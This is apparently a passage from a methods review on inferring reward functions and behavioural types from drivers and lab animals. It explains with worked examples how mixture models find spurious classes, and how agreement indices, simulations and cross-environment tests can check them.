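Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with known rewards and biases such as short-sightedness and optimism. Treating a biased person as merely noisy could give a worse estimate of the reward than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the initial guess. Assuming the right kind of bias with the wrong strength still did better than assuming noise.

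Planning can also hide a real difference in reward. In one driving example, a far-sighted driver behaves the same way whether they prefer high or low speed. Only a short-sighted driver reveals the preference, by starting to overtake if they prefer high speed. No mixture model could separate the two kinds of far-sighted driver from such recordings, however much data it had.

### Tidy classes from a smooth spread

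Even with complete features and perfectly rational drivers, a mixture model will find types where none exist. Suppose ten drivers each pass 100 junctions. The first takes the motorway at 5 of them, the second at 15, and so on up to 95 for the tenth, so their preferences are evenly spread. The table shows what a mixture model finds when each driver's whole record is treated as one trajectory. The preference is the difference in Q between the motorway and the side road when β = 1.

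| K | Motorway share in each class | Preference for the motorway | Drivers in each class | Log-likelihood per choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 10 | −0.693 |
| 2 | 0.25, 0.75 | −1.10, 1.10 | 5, 5 | −0.569 |
| 3 | 0.15, 0.50, 0.85 | −1.73, 0, 1.73 | 3, 4, 3 | −0.542 |
| 4 | 0.10, 0.35, 0.65, 0.90 | −2.20, −0.62, 0.62, 2.20 | 2, 3, 3, 2 | −0.532 |

With two classes, a researcher would probably call them "avoids motorways" and "prefers motorways". With three, an "indifferent" class appears between them. The two-class model groups the driver with 45 motorway choices with the driver who has 5, and puts the driver with 55 in the other class, although the drivers with 45 and 55 are much more alike than those with 5 and 45. The odds in favour of the assigned class are still about 59,000 to 1 for both the driver with 45 and the driver with 55.

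The usual checks do not detect the error. If the same drivers make the same number of motorway choices in a second recording, the held-out scores will equal those in the table. These scores rise steeply from one class to two and only slightly after that, which many researchers would take as evidence for two types. The Bayesian information criterion, computed from the 1,000 choices, is best with four classes.

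The variation within each class does reveal the error. If all five drivers in the first class really took the motorway with probability 0.25, their shares over 100 junctions would have a standard deviation of about 0.04, but the actual figure is 0.14. Researchers could make this comparison for any fitted class, and could plot separate estimates for each individual to see whether there is a gap between the classes. They could also fit a model in which preferences vary smoothly and compare its held-out score with the mixture's. Sun and colleagues made a similar comparison for roundabout drivers, and the continuous model predicted better than the three-class model.

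### Measuring agreement between fits

To compare two fits, researchers can count pairs. Ten drivers make 45 pairs. In the example above, 20 pairs share a class when K is 2, 12 share a class when K is 3, and 8 share a class in both fits. If the two groupings were unrelated, about 20 × 12 / 45 = 5.33 pairs would share a class in both by chance. The adjusted Rand index subtracts this figure from the observed overlap and from the largest overlap one could hope for, taken as the average of 20 and 12:

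(8 − 5.33) / (16 − 5.33) = 0.25

The index is low because the new middle class takes two drivers from each of the old classes. If there were two kinds of driver, a third class would more likely have split one kind, for instance into three drivers and two. Then 14 pairs of drivers would have shared a class in both solutions, and the index would have been 0.72. Drivers of the same type should mostly stay together as K grows, whereas the class boundaries move if drivers vary along a continuum.

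A method can score low on this index just by splitting behaviours into smaller groups. The 12 groups that Mone and colleagues found for the robot arm scored only 0.63 against the six built-in behaviours, but a method that split each of six equally common behaviours exactly in half and made no other error would score 0.62.

The same calculation works for fits from two random seeds with the same K, and it does not depend on how the classes are numbered. Researchers have to pair up the classes before they can compare policies or reward maps. Snoswell and colleagues' method can do this even when the numbers of classes differ, by letting a class split its weight between several partners. In the driver example, the low class has weight 0.5, of which 0.3 would go to the new low class and 0.2 to the middle one. The method measures the value an agent loses by following one reward when the other is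 true, and finds the pairing with the lowest total loss. Because this loss depends on which reward counts as true, a comparison between two fits should run in both directions.

*Diurnal rhythms of choice* fitted two kinds of switching model to rats' decisions and found that, in every animal, the models' hidden states agreed more than chance would predict. Agreement better than chance is a weak standard, because it rules out unrelated states but allows large differences.

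How stable the results appear also depends on which parts of the analysis researchers repeat. In an analysis of a monkey's drawings, *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* reports an average index of 0.84 for the match between 19 known types of stroke and clusters from ten random seeds. The seeds affected only the final clustering, which used the same learned representation each time. For a switching reward model, a fair test would repeat the whole fit, including the division into states if that involves any randomness.

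### Simulating animals with one reward

Another test estimates how often an analysis would find several classes in animals that have only one reward function. Researchers would fit a single reward function to the real data, simulate a dataset of the same size from it, and run the complete analysis on the simulated data, including the selection of trajectories and the choice of K. If they do this 99 times and a second class improves the score at least as much as it did in the real data in four of the simulations, the p-value is (4 + 1) / (99 + 1) = 0.05.

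The simulated animals should be as realistic as a single shared reward allows. If real mice tend to go forward at junctions and the simulated ones do not, a model with extra classes may fit the real data better merely because of that habit. A second set of simulations should give each animal its own reward, drawn from a smooth distribution. If those data produce equally clear classes, the original classes are not evidence that the animals fall into distinct types.

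### Taking rewards to another cohort or maze

Testing a new cohort in the same maze can show whether a reward class recurs. Changing the environment can distinguish rewards that produce the same policy in the original maze.

Observing behaviour in a second environment helps identify the reward only if the two environments differ enough. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example with two places, where the agent likes being in the second. In one environment, its actions do not affect where it goes next, so an agent that disliked the second place would behave the same way. In another, its actions affect this very slightly, so the reversed reward still fits almost as well. In a third, the agent can decide whether to stay in the second place, and an agent following the reversed reward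 would leave it, although the original agent likes being there.

Knowing the agent's exact policy in the first two environments would rule out the reversed reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that when the record of behaviour is limited, the environments must also differ enough. Two laboratories with nearly identical mazes could therefore agree on a wrong reward. Opening a shortcut between two branches of the mouse labyrinth would be a stronger test. A reward for reaching the port predicts that thirsty mice will come to use the shortcut, while a reward that only encodes their usual turns does not.

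Disagreement between published maps is also hard to interpret. Lazzati and Metelli (*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, 2025) point out that every method needs a rule for choosing among the rewards that explain the same behaviour. Some methods take any reward that fits, while others average over many. Even a rule that treats all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely favours some policies over others. So two studies could publish different maps for mice that behave identically. Before comparing maps, researchers should apply the same rule to both datasets, such as the average that Lazzati and Metelli derive.

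### A benchmark from decision strategies

Research on decision strategies shows what more thorough testing looks like. Ashwood, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *Mice alternate between discrete strategies during perceptual decision-making*, looked for hidden strategies, not rewards. Ashwood and Pillow also worked on dynamic IRL. In the main task, a pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a wheel to report the side. In strategy k, the probability of choosing right is

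1 / (1 + exp(−wₖ · x))

where x contains the strength and side of the pattern, a constant for side bias, the previous choice, and the previous rewarded side. The active strategy follows a Markov chain, as in the switching reward models. With only four weights per strategy and no planning, the model avoids the ambiguity of reward functions.

Ashwood and colleagues fitted the model to three datasets.

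| Task | Subjects | Strategies | Description |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Side of a pattern | 37 mice | 3 | Engaged, biased left, biased right |
| Rate of a flashing light | 15 mice | 4 | Engaged, biased left, biased right, "win-stay" |
| Strength of visual motion | 27 people | 2 | Fairly engaged, with opposite biases |

Engaged mice relied mainly on the pattern, and the median mouse was engaged in 69% of trials. In all 37 mice, the three-strategy model predicted held-out sessions better than a single-strategy model did. It also outperformed the standard account of careless errors, in which these errors occur independently from trial to trial.

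The researchers tested whether the strategies were really parts of a continuum. A model with gradually drifting weights predicted the choices of all 37 mice less well than the model with discrete strategies. The two models scored about equally on choices simulated from smoothly varying weights, so smooth variation of that kind would not explain the discrete model's clear advantage in the real mice. The researchers also showed that the method recovered known parameters from simulated datasets.

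Response times also supported the division, because they differed between engaged and biased trials in all 37 mice even though the model did not use them. Four other mice that had never experienced blocks of trials favouring one side showed similar strategies, so those blocks did not create the biases.

The number of strategies was less certain. In the main task, the score still rose slightly with four and five strategies, but the researchers kept three for simplicity and interpretability. Adding a fourth mostly split the "engaged" strategy into two versions with slightly different biases. They fitted the pooled data from 20 starting points and began each animal's fit from the best result, so some of the similarity between mice in one dataset comes from the method. That can't explain why engaged and biased strategies appeared in both mouse datasets, because each dataset was pooled and fitted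 separately.

Later work has repeated part of the result. Mohammadi, Pillow and colleagues (2026), in *Strategy-dependent causal relationships between large-scale cortical activity and perceptual decisions*, found an engaged strategy and two side-biased ones in mice on another task. They also switched off regions of the cortex, which tended to increase side bias when mice were engaged and reduce it when they were already biased. This strongly supports the division, because the same intervention had opposite effects in states that the model had inferred from choices.

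*Decision-making dynamics are predicted by arousal and uninstructed movements* reports that mice switch between several performance states in both an auditory and a visual task. In the two rats that *Diurnal rhythms of choice* examined closely, three states differed mainly in how strongly the stimulus influenced the choice. Variation in engagement has therefore been found in rats as well as mice, but there is no clear evidence yet of the side-biased strategies in rats.
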